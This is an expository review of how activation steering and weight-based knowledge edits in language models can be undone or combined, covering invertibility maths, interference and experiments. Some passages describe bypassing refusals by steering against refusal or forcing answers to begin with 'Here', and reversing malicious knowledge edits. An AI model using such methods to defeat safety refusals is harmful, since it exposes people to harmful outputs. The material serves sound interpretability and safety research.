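# Undoing and combining edits to a language model's activations and knowledge

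## What is an activation edit, and what would undoing it mean?

An activation edit changes the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text, so that the model writes something different without being retrained. The simplest kind adds the same list of numbers to the model's internal state at every word, which can be enough to turn stiff prose into slang or make the model answer in German. Researchers also edit a model's weights, the stored numbers that training produced, by rewriting a single fact or by training the model further on pairs of better and worse answers. Someone who has made an edit may later want to undo it, or to make a second one without spoiling the first. Whether either is possible depends a good deal on what "undo" means, and researchers use the word for quite different things.

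### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The small models in Akar's *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) have between 26 and 36 of them. In each layer a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

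h ← h + attention output

h ← h + MLP output

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, and the residual stream is the running sum that the layers build up. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model whose residual stream holds 3,584 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

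Akar points out that because the stream is a sum, it carries anything added at one layer forward to every later layer. A single addition can therefore change the output. Later layers also compute with the edit, which matters when someone tries to remove it.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as a topic, a tone, or whether a statement in the text is true. Most work on activation edits assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. For example, if f is a vector of length one for casual tone, the inner product f·h (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) is the amount of casualness in an activation h, and moving h along f should make the text more casual. An early example came from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the one for "queen".

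Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, so there is no single direction in which to add or subtract Tuesday. The weak version is much harder to refute, but it is also vaguer. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the test data. The weak version suffices for steering, which needs only a direction that works well enough for the feature at hand. Researchers have found usable directions for sentiment, refusal and tone, among others.

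### Making and using a steering vector

Suppose the aim is a casual tone. One collects a set of casual prompts and a set of formal ones, runs both through the model, and records the activation at one chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activation over the casual prompts) − (mean activation over the formal prompts)

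Whatever the two sets have in common, such as subject matter, drops out in the subtraction, and v points from formal towards casual. To use it, one adds it to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + a v

The steering strength a is a signed number. A larger positive value should make the text more casual, a negative value should make it more formal, and zero turns the edit off.

There is a simple argument for using averages. Suppose the prompts or answers come in pairs, one casual and one formal. The ideal vector would move every formal activation onto its casual partner, but no single vector will do this for all pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the vector with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the pairwise differences, which is the same as the difference of means when both sides have equal numbers. On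 the paper's multiple-choice questions about refusal, a Llama chat model picked the intended answer 90% of the time when steered with the mean difference, compared with 80% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 64% for one taken from the direction in which the differences vary most.

Steering that works well on average can still fail in many individual cases. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama 2 model on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour and attitudes. For about a third of the questions, adding the steering vector made the intended answer less likely relative to its alternative. This share ranged from 3% on the best set to 50% on the worst.

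Two sets of prompts that should differ only in tone often also differ in length, syntax or answer format. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the vector may then encode these accidental differences instead of the intended concept. For example, if the casual prompts are shorter, v partly encodes shortness.

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, between formal and casual tone. They built v differently, by averaging ten directions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set), but applied it by the same formula, at layer 20, with strengths from −150 to 100. Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" when steered towards formality, and with "LIT last night!" when steered the other way.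 In six languages not used to find the directions, the average formality score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.548 at the formal end to 0.245 at the casual end. Another language model gave the scores, which correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62) in the four languages where people checked them.

### Edits to the weights

A knowledge edit makes the model give a new answer about one fact. A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris", and the edit replaces the object, say with Rome, while answers about other subjects should stay as they were. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, study methods that do this by changing the model's weights directly. In the simplest case the change is one small matrix, added to the weight matrix W of a single layer:

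W' = W + u wᵀ

Here u and w are vectors, and u wᵀ is the table of all products of their entries. For an input k, the edited layer returns

W'k = Wk + (w·k) u

So the edit multiplies the fixed vector u by a number that depends on the input and adds the result to the layer's output. The editor picks w so that this number is large when k is the Eiffel Tower's key, the vector that identifies it inside the layer, and close to zero for the keys of other subjects. The vector u supplies the difference between the value the layer used to return for that key and the new value. A closed-form formula gives the update once the key and the new value are known.

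Written this way, the knowledge edit looks a lot like steering. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image models, describes weight changes of this form as steering vectors whose strength depends on the input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to fine-tuning in general. For a given input, any change to a layer's weights has the same effect as adding some vector to that layer's output. A steering vector is the special case where the added vector is the same for every input.

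The comparison is looser still for preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt so that it favours the one marked as better. In a common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, using a frozen copy of the earlier model as the reference point. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives an angry and a neutral reply to the same query as an example of a suitable pair. In its full form, this training adjusts all the weights. Nobody chooses a direction in advance, and nothing in the finished weights shows which part encodes the new preference. The only complete record of the edit is a copy of the old weights or, equivalently, the task vector, which is the weights after training minus the weights before.

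### Three meanings of "undo"

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, define the reversibility of an adaptation as the extent to which one can undo or adjust it without lasting side effects on the model. They add that researchers rarely measure it because the answer often seems trivial: fine-tuning is hard to reverse, and methods that leave the weights unchanged are easy to reverse. That is reasonable if undoing an edit means switching it off, since setting *a* to zero before the next prompt restores the original model. However, much of the research on undoing edits has a different goal.

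**Cancellation** means adding a vector and later subtracting it to return to the unedited state. Algebraically, h + a v − a v = h for any vector v, including one that has no meaning.

**Opposite effect** is the expectation that if adding v to an unedited model's activations makes its text casual, subtracting v from them instead will make the text formal. Im and Li write that subtracting an effective steering vector "should have the opposite effect". This is a natural expectation, but it depends on how the model responds and does not follow from the arithmetic.

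**Restoration** means making the model behave as it did before the edit, by any method. This is easiest with a stored record of the edit. Jiang and colleagues address a harder case, in which only the edited model is available, without the original weights or the full list of edits.

A toy model with a single number shows how the three differ. The number represents casualness and starts at 0, and the edit adds 2. A later layer adds half of the value it receives, so the model ends at 3. Subtracting 2 at the start instead would give −3, exactly the opposite effect. But adding 2 at the start and subtracting it after the layer has run gives 3 − 2 = 1 rather than 0. Cancellation fails because the layer has already added its half.

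If the layer now responds only to positive values, adding 2 and immediately subtracting it still gives 0, so the two edits cancel. But they don't have opposite effects when applied separately, because +2 leads to 3 and −2 leads to −2. If we instead keep the +2 edit and retrain the layer to add −2 whenever it receives 2, the model ends at 0, as it did before the edit. Retraining has restored the original result without cancelling the edit.

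All of this also happens in real models. The tone vector of Kialy and colleagues was lopsided in the way just described, with most of its effect on the casual side. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of restoration without cancellation in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They found a direction for brief answers by the difference of means, built it into the weights of five chat models, and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction data. In one of them, SOLAR-10.7B, the mean answer length fell from 126.5 tokens to 72.1 after the edit and rose to 128.2 after fine-tuning. The model behaved as if the edit were gone, but the edit was almost intact in the weights. Fine-tuning had reversed only 0.4% of it on average across all their runs, including runs with a second edit that suppressed refusals. SOLAR is the extreme case, since the three Llama models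 stayed as brief as the edit had made them or became briefer.

So an output that looks normal is weak evidence that the internal state is normal. Shih and colleagues point out that two runs can reach the same answer by different computations. In the two models they tested, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change the task itself produces in the activation, yet the answers moved in the intended direction.

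Cancellation can also succeed without restoration. Suppose a user steers a model into a casual voice by adding v to its activations for one paragraph, then stops. The model still attends to that paragraph as it generates new tokens, so it may well continue in the same voice.

Removing a factual edit can restore the model's original behaviour even when the opposite of that edit is hard to define. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) describes an editor that gives every edit its own entry in a lookup table. Deleting the entry brings back the model's original answer, right or wrong, and the other edits keep working. But "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has no obvious opposite. Subtracting u wᵀ from an unedited layer pushes its output away from Rome but not towards any particular city.

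### Why undoing and combining belong together

If every feature's direction were at right angles to all the others, one could study the removal of an edit without considering the rest of the model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, states that two features can change independently only if the inner product of their directions is zero. Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and if they do, the directions cannot all be at right angles.

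Suppose the unit vectors v and b represent casual tone and brevity, and their inner product is 0.3. Adding 10v and 10b to an activation moves it by 13 along b, with 10 coming from the brevity edit and 3 from the casual-tone edit. The extra 3 is interference, an unintended change to one feature caused by an edit aimed at another. Subtracting 10v at the same spot reduces the shift along b from 13 to 10, so the answers may get longer even though the brevity edit hasn't changed.

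The problem is worse when nobody recorded how strong the casual edit was. The obvious substitute is projection, which removes the activation's whole component along v. If the original activation had no such component, projection removes 13 units along v, 3 of which came from the brevity edit. This leaves a shift of 9.1 along b, less than the 10 that the brevity edit alone would give.

Side effects can be more harmful than a change in answer length. Braun cites an earlier finding that steering a model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Removing the positive sentiment later is likely to change the refusal rate again.

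Edits to facts raise the same problem inside a weight matrix. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that contains both malicious edits and useful corrections. An earlier reversal method deletes the dominant components of the edited matrix, which hold most of the edited information, so it removes the corrections along with the malicious edits. Reversing only the malicious edits requires measuring how much the edits overlap.

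## Which kinds of edit can be reversed exactly?

An edit to an activation is a function that takes the vector h the model computed and returns another vector h'. The edit can be reversed exactly from h' alone if and only if each h' can come from only one h. Before any later layer has used h', whether this holds depends only on the edit's formula.

In the table, v is any vector, d is a vector of length one, M is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector.

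| Edit | Formula for h' | Inverse | Needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + a v | h' − a v | v and a |
| Projection | h − (h·d)d | none | h·d for every activation |
| Partial projection (a ≠ 1) | h − a(h·d)d | h' + (a/(1−a))(h'·d)d | d and a |
| Reflection | h − 2(h·d)d | the same formula | d |
| Setting a feature to c | h − (h·d)d + c d | none | h·d for every activation |
| Affine map | M h + b | M⁻¹(h' − b), if M⁻¹ exists | M and b |
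| Rotation by an angle | turn h by φ in a plane | turn h' by −φ | the plane and φ |
| Rotation to an angle | turn h until it reaches θ | none | the old angle for every activation |

### Addition and projection

If an activation is h = (3, 1) and the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8), adding 2d gives (4.2, 2.6), and subtracting 2d gives (3, 1) again. Subtracting 2d undoes this edit for every token, apart from rounding errors, without needing a record of the original h.

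Projection computes the activation's score along d, h·d = 2.6, and subtracts 2.6d, which gives (1.44, −1.08). But the activation (4.44, 2.92), whose score is 5, also ends up at (1.44, −1.08), as does every other point on the line through the two activations. Adding 2.6d back therefore restores only the first activation.

In the Qwen model with 3,584 numbers per token, a projection deletes only one dimension and leaves the other 3,583 unchanged. Anyone who saved the token's score along that dimension can restore it. But each token has its own score at each layer where the projection runs, so the record grows with the length of the text.

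Deleting the score may leave some information about the feature behind. If casual prompts tend to be short, for example, whatever encodes length may still carry some information about tone. Methods for concept erasure, which try to remove all information about a property, have the same problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that a nonlinear predictor may still recover the property after an erasure that defeats every linear one. Such a predictor could help someone estimate the deleted score, but not compute it exactly.

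However, real activations fill only part of the space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. It proves that steered activations almost surely match those of no prompt at all. A projection that removes a direction d would merge the activations of two real prompts only if they differed by an exact multiple of d, which seems very unlikely. So in principle one could identify the original by trying every prompt, but the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. Anyone who still has the text can run it through the unedited model instead.

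### Partial projection and reflection

Removing only a share a of the score avoids the loss:

h' = h − a(h·d)d

The new score is (1 − a) times the old one, so dividing by 1 − a recovers the old one. With a = 0.5, (3, 1) becomes (2.22, −0.04), whose score is 1.3. Doubling that score gives back (3, 1). This fails only at a = 1, where it would divide by zero. Just below 1, the inverse exists but magnifies rounding error. At a = 0.99, it multiplies the remaining score and any rounding error in it by 100.

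When *a* is negative, the edit amplifies the feature. Glass and colleagues made their brevity edit this way. They used a separate strength for each layer because doubling the component everywhere had produced degenerate text in early tests. Unlike addition, amplification does not change an activation whose score is zero.

At a = 2, the edit reverses the score's sign and keeps its size. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this reflection to swap a concept for its absence. The reflection sends (3, 1) to (−0.12, −3.16), and applying it again restores (3, 1). It is therefore its own inverse, unlike the edit at a = 1, which has no inverse.

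### Choosing a reference point

Projection sets the score to zero, which is a sensible way to remove a feature only if a zero score means the feature is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that it usually doesn't. Typical activations lie far from the zero vector, and most behaviours are typically present to some degree. Suppose formal prompts average 3 along the tone direction and casual ones average 7. A score of 0 is then well outside the usual range, so there is no reason to expect it to produce ordinary formal prose.

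Their remedy is to measure the feature from a reference point. Let r⁻ be the mean activation without the behaviour, r⁺ the mean with it, and r = r⁺ − r⁻. The edit is

h' = h − (part of h along r) + (part of r⁻ along r) + a r

The last two terms follow from two requirements. With a = 0, the average component along r should match that of examples without the behaviour, and with a = 1 it should match that of examples with it. In the tone example, a = 0 sets every score to 3 and a = 1 sets every score to 7. Ordinary addition and projection each use only some of these terms. In ordinary addition a = 0 means no edit, whereas here it means "as formal as the average formal prompt".

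That makes the strength easier to interpret but doesn't make the edit reversible, because every activation still ends up with the same score. Adding back an average component after a projection doesn't make it reversible either. The scores of (3, 1) and (4.44, 2.92) average 3.8, and projecting both and then adding 3.8d puts both at (3.72, 1.96). This is the mean of the two originals, but the difference between them is lost. The erasure formula in *LEACE* (2023) includes a constant shift to keep the mean of the activations unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain projection is a special case of that method, valid when the activations average zero and their entries are uncorrelated with unit variance.

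Whether an affine map has an inverse depends only on its matrix, because the constant b can always be subtracted. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) contains an invertible example, which subtracts the midpoint of the two class means from a score and divides the result by half the distance between the means. In the tone example, this turns 3 into −1 and 7 into 1, and multiplying by 2 and then adding 5 reverses it.

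Sometimes the missing information needed to reverse an edit is a label rather than a score. *Representation Surgery* (2024) considers edits that alter only the activations in one class, such as the formal ones, so that their mean matches the mean of the other class. The edit with the smallest squared change adds the difference between the means to each activation in the first class. Subtracting that difference undoes the edit, but only if we know which activations were moved. The two classes now have the same mean and may overlap, so an activation's position may not show whether it was moved, but a yes-or-no label stored for each activation would.

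Setting a minimum loses less information than setting a fixed value. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a chat model's default assistant character from other characters it can play. Its "activation capping" raises any score below a floor to the floor and leaves higher scores unchanged. The original score is therefore unknown only when the result is exactly at the floor, because it could have been any score at or below it. The floor is the 25th percentile of scores in the calibration data, so about a quarter of those activations would lose their original score. The share may be quite different on other data, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages.

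### Rescaling and rotation

Addition changes an activation's length as well as its direction, and some methods restore the length afterwards. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compare six steering methods, one of which is

h' = |h| (h + a d) / |h + a d|

where |h| is the length of h. Subtracting a d no longer reverses this. In the running example (4.2, 2.6) shrinks to (2.69, 1.66), and subtracting 2d leaves (1.49, 0.06), nowhere near (3, 1). One has to undo the shrinking first, and the factor isn't on record. It can still be worked out if a is smaller than the length of h. The original had the same length as h', and only one positive multiple of h' has that length again once a d is subtracted from it.

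With a stronger push, there may be two such multiples. For example, let d be (1, 0) and a be 7. The activations (−4, 3) and (−3, 4) both have length 5. Addition moves them to (3, 3) and (4, 4), and rescaling then moves both to (3.54, 3.54). A method that rescales every activation to one fixed length loses the original length at any strength.

Rotating an activation keeps its length without a separate correction. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, propose rotation because a suitable strength for addition depends on the length of the activations, which tends to grow from layer to layer. Models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also rescale the activation before each attention and MLP component, so its direction should matter more than its length. They rotate only the part of the activation that lies in a fixed plane containing the feature's direction.

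Vu and Nguyen describe two versions of rotation. Rotating every activation by the same angle can be reversed exactly by rotating it back, but rotating every activation to the same angle cannot, because the result doesn't preserve the original angles. For instance, rotating (3, 1) until it points along d gives (1.90, 2.53), and so does rotating any other vector of that length in the plane. Vu and Nguyen prefer to rotate to a set angle in practice, since they want to reach a position where the behaviour is strong. In their main tests they also rotate only activations with a positive score, so undoing the edit would require a record of which activations were rotated and their original angles.

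Rotation is therefore not inherently more reversible than addition. Reversibility depends on whether the edit shifts a quantity by a known amount or overwrites it. Aparin and Gaintseva also test an addition that picks a separate strength for each token, so that every edited activation makes the same chosen angle with d. If the cosine of that angle is 0.8, both (3, 1) and (4.44, 2.92) move to (2.88, 0.84), so reversing the edit requires knowing the strength used for each token. Another of their methods turns each activation towards d by a fixed angle but stops at d. An activation that starts within that angle of d ends up pointing exactly along d and keeps only its original length.

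Their experiments support part of the case for rotation. Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, linear classifiers did about as well on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals, while classifiers given only the length performed close to chance. But keeping the length fixed was harmful under strong steering. When they rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 with d, making the result 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered task changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying by a known factor such as 1.2 can be reversed, so the added length makes the edit no harder to undo.

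Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), who extend rotation to several behaviours in *ORBIT*, point out another weakness. Rotation only redirects what is already in the plane, so it may do little when the feature's signal starts out weak.

### Projection in the weights

A projection can also become a permanent part of the model. Suppose a matrix W turns an input z into the vector Wz, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Removing the component of Wz along d has the same effect as replacing W with

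W' = W − d(Wᵀd)ᵀ

The subtracted matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector, Wᵀd. The subtraction has the same form as a simple knowledge edit, W + u wᵀ, with u = −d and w = Wᵀd.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), with d = (0.6, 0.8) as before. Then Wᵀd = (3, 2), and W' has the rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). No calculation on W' alone can recover the pair (3, 2), because adding d times any other pair to W' gives a matrix that the same edit would also turn into W'. If the editor saved the pair, adding d(3, 2)ᵀ to W' restores W exactly. A saved copy of the original weights also works.

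Undoing a projection made in the weights requires a much smaller record than undoing one made in the running model. The deleted score for an input z is (Wᵀd)·z, so saving the vector Wᵀd for each matrix covers every future input without logging each token. A full edit of the kind Glass and colleagues describe changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream (typically the token embeddings and the attention and MLP outputs of each layer), so it needs one saved vector for each.

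Partial edits need even less. The brevity edit has the form W' = W + a d(Wᵀd)ᵀ with a positive a, and its inverse is

W = W' − (a/(1+a)) d(W'ᵀd)ᵀ

The direction and each layer's strength are enough to reverse the edit, provided that nobody has trained the model further since. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form of edit from a different starting point. It looks for a rank-one change to a single attention head or MLP neuron that alters the component's output only along the steering vector, and that is strongest on the inputs where the component already contributes most to that direction. The solution again pairs the steering vector with Wᵀ times that vector. Each edit therefore strengthens or weakens what the component already writes along the direction, and it destroys information only if its strength cancels that contribution completely.

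Ordinary addition contributes the same vector whatever the input, so it cannot be built into a weight matrix. It needs a bias, a constant that some layers add to their output. If the layer has one, an editor can add the vector to the bias and later subtract it.

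## Can an edit be cancelled after later layers have used it?

Subtracting a vector immediately after adding it restores the activation exactly, but if a layer has run in between, the subtraction usually doesn't fully cancel the edit. For example, if a layer receives a number x and returns x + max(0, x), it returns −1 when x = −1. If we add 3 first, the layer receives 2 and returns 4, and subtracting 3 afterwards gives 1 instead of −1. The difference of 2 comes from the max(0, x) term, which the edit raised from 0 to 2.

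The same goes for any layer that adds its output f(h) to the activation h it receives. Adding a v before the layer and subtracting it afterwards gives

h + a v + f(h + a v) − a v = h + f(h + a v)

The unedited result is h + f(h), so the leftover is f(h + a v) − f(h). In the one-number example, this is 2 from x = −1, 3 from x = 1 and 0 from x = −5, so no fixed correction works for every input. An exact repair has to recover the layer's input from its output, subtract the edit and run the layer again. Starting from x = −1, the edited output is 4, which can only have come from an input of 2. Subtracting the edit of 3 gives −1, and running the layer on −1 gives the unedited result, −1.

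The algebra says nothing about whether the leftover is large enough to change the model's answer. That takes an experiment.

### Subtracting a steering vector at a later layer

Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model carry out a task such as translating a word. They wrote prompts with ten worked examples and a query. In the correct version, each example has its proper output (dog → perro, cat → gato). In the shuffled version, the same outputs are paired with the wrong inputs (dog → gato, cat → perro), so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then copied the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention component, from correct prompts into shuffled ones and selected the heads that most improved the answer. The function vector is the average output of those heads over 45 correct prompts, converted into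 a residual-stream vector. Adding it to the last token of a shuffled prompt makes the model more likely to do the task.

To test cancellation, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The subtraction left in place everything the layers in between had computed from the edit. They built eight vectors for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, from four word-level tasks, and kept the seven per model that had a clear effect.

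In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector removed the task effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The first layer at which much of the effect survived subtraction was between 22 and 24 in Qwen, which has 28 layers, and between 18 and 25 in Llama, which has 32. The vectors had been added at layers 7 and 8, chosen by calibration, so in most cases the answer still reverted after ten or more layers had processed the edit.

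This means the effect still depends on the added vector itself. If an early layer had turned the vector into a separate record that the task is translation, that record would have remained after the subtraction. Subtracting the vector can also cancel the edit's effect on the answer without cancelling all of its effect on the activations. The layers in between are nonlinear, so some change to the activations almost certainly remained, but not enough to make the model perform the task.

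The experiment doesn't show how the late layers use the vector, and the effect's survival after layer 22 doesn't prove that a task-specific state has formed there. Matched comparison vectors began to affect the answer at layers 9–15 in Qwen and 8–10 in Llama, so other vectors also matter by the time the task effect survives subtraction. One simple explanation, that the vector means "give the correct answer", failed a separate test. Shih and colleagues kept the task fixed but used the prompt to vary which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%, but the steering vector's effect did not switch labels when the assignment did.

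### Natural and steered activations

One reason so little remains after the subtraction may be that the vector never puts the model into the state it would reach by itself. Shih and colleagues tested this on one effective setting per model, with 64 new prompts each. Qwen's task was to convert verbs to the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English to Spanish.

The natural change is the difference between the last token's activations on a shuffled prompt and on its correct counterpart, at the layer where steering happens. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, which gives the ratios of 77 and 26.

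Their reference edit copied the last token's activation from the correct run into the shuffled run at the steering layer and every later layer. It produced the target answer on all 64 prompts in both models. The table gives the other edits' average gain for the target answer over an alternative, as a share of the reference edit's gain.

| Edit to the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
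|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, steering layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Function vector, full length | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural activation, steering layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector for a different task, full length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, full length | 18% | −32% |

The function vector has almost no effect at its natural size. Inserting the real activation from the correct run at only one layer also has almost no effect, so the vector's weakness isn't just due to its being a poor copy. A single natural-sized change to one token apparently can't outweigh the rest of the shuffled prompt. The full-length vector works because it is far larger than anything the task produces at that point.

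Length alone isn't enough either, at least in Llama, where only the correct vector helped. In Qwen, a vector for an unrelated task did slightly better than the correct one, so it is hard to interpret the edit as writing the task into the model. These results come from only two settings, chosen because steering worked well in them. The task state could also still exist at other tokens or across several layers.

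### An edit that the model computes from

The same paper describes an edit that does behave like a stored value. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on a puzzle in which a sequence of moves changes a state, and the model writes down the state after every move. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, the researchers changed the layer 12 activation to the pattern typical of the opposite value. The written token stayed the same, so the text showed one value and the activation encoded the other.

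The model then applied the next move to the edited value. It gave the matching next state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for the same kind of edit in random directions. Changing the upcoming move also changed the result to match, as expected if the model computes from the edited value. In traces the model wrote itself, it stayed on the edited path about 86% of the time at each of the next three states in the second version, and less reliably in the first.

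A function vector built for the first version of the puzzle again gave fairly similar answers through a quite different internal change. It put 64% of next states on target, but only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that holds the bit.

Timing matters much more when cancelling an edit of this sort. In the first version of the puzzle, a single attention connection at layer 22 accounted for 94% of the effect. It copies the bit from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next state. Subtracting the edit at the original token before layer 22 should therefore still remove most of its influence. Subtracting it there later will not undo the copy at the other token or the new state that the model soon writes based on it.

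### Why steered activations match no prompt

Function vectors produce activations far from the ones the task produces naturally. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues mentioned earlier covers steering vectors in general. They proved that, with probability one, no prompt produces the same activations as steering.

Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so one can list them all. Their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Intuitively, then, adding a steering vector to one of these activations is extremely unlikely to produce the activation of another prompt.

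To make this precise, take a prompt s to steer and a candidate prompt s' to compare it with, and let Θ stand for all the model's weights. Define

g(Θ) = |activation for s' − steered activation for s|²

A match means g(Θ) = 0. The proof requires g to be real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, so for each pair of prompts, one choice of weights with g positive is enough to show that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of producing a match. Because there are only countably many pairs, the probability that any of them match is also zero.

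The assumptions are fairly mild. The nonlinear function inside the MLP must be real-analytic, which holds for the common GELU but not for max(0, x). The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient steps. The steering vector can be random, or a difference of means over a fixed set of prompts with at least two on each side. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next.

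The proof is about exact activations, so it doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the steered behaviour, although Mishra and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. Many different activations lead to the same next token, so a prompt can produce the same text with different activations. The theorem also counts even a tiny difference in activations as a mismatch, though it would hardly affect the output. The paper leaves near matches to future work, along with the rounding that occurs when a model stores numbers at low precision.

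In the paper's own experiments, prompting and steering sometimes lead to the same behaviour. Steering against refusal makes a small Llama model answer harmful requests, and so does a prompt with 32 to 64 examples of such answers. As the number of examples grew, the model refused less often, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering. In the same model, forcing the answer to begin with the word "Here" worked about as well as steering, with success rates of 96% and 98%, compared with 16% when neither was used.

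However, the "Here" trick never worked on one Llama model that had extra training against attacks on its activations, while steering succeeded 91% of the time. Some other prompt might still work, but we can't determine from the theorem whether one exists.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that, under a mild condition, changing the activation of one existing token can give exactly the same output from a single attention head as adding a token to the prompt, if the rest of the context is held fixed. The change adjusts how much attention the existing token receives and what it passes on, so that it contributes as much as both tokens would have together. The match is exact only for a certain set of activations at the token doing the attending. The error grows as that token's activation moves away from this set, and in OLMo 3 7B it also tended to grow with the number of prompt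 or steered tokens.

The most useful result in Mishra and colleagues for undoing an edit is that steered activations stay close to those the same prompt produces without steering. Given the activations at every position, one can recover a prompt token by token, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the token that matches. This recovered the prompts exactly from unedited activations. With steered activations no token matched, but picking the nearest one recovered the original prompt in most cases, with small errors in the rest. Running the recovered prompt without steering brought back the ordinary response, so this offers a way to restore the model's behaviour without knowing the vector or its strength. The test covered three small models and ten prompts for each of two vectors, so the result may not hold everywhere.

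### After the edit is switched off

In the cases so far, the edit and its reversal both happen while the model processes one stretch of text. When a model writes a long answer, an edit also leaves traces after someone switches it off. The most obvious is the text the model wrote while the edit was on, such as the casual paragraph described earlier.

The other trace is in the key-value cache. For every token, each attention component computes a key, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the content they receive. (These are separate from the keys and values of knowledge editing.) The model stores both to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Steering at layer 10 changes the stored keys and values of the steered tokens in all later layers. Setting the steering strength to zero afterwards affects only new tokens and leaves the old entries unchanged.

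Zhu and Zhu tested how much of an edit survives in these two ways by starting to steer at the last token of the prompt and stopping after one or five tokens. Across five tasks and four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, this short edit often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. In one example, steering only the final prompt token made the model open with "Sorry" and carry on refusing. That could be simply because a refusal usually follows "Sorry", but the short edit also influenced whether a maths answer appeared in plain text or in a box, which is settled only after a long stretch of reasoning.

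However, they chose the strength separately for each duration, so a one-token edit may be much stronger than the edit it replaces. They also note that their experiments can't show whether the effect persists through the text or through altered internal states.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, separates the two. The edit is a vector that stops a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, from rechecking its work. Vitenko added it only at paragraph breaks, where the model might otherwise write "Wait", and then ran 789 answers (1.93 million tokens) written under steering through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. Because the text was identical in both runs, any difference at an unsteered position had to come through the cache.

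About 1% of tokens came directly after a steered break, and the edit changed their probability by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of them had ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. The edit changed the words at the start of each paragraph, and nearly all of its effect on later words came through that text. If this holds more widely, clearing the cache after such an edit would have little effect as long as the steered text remains.

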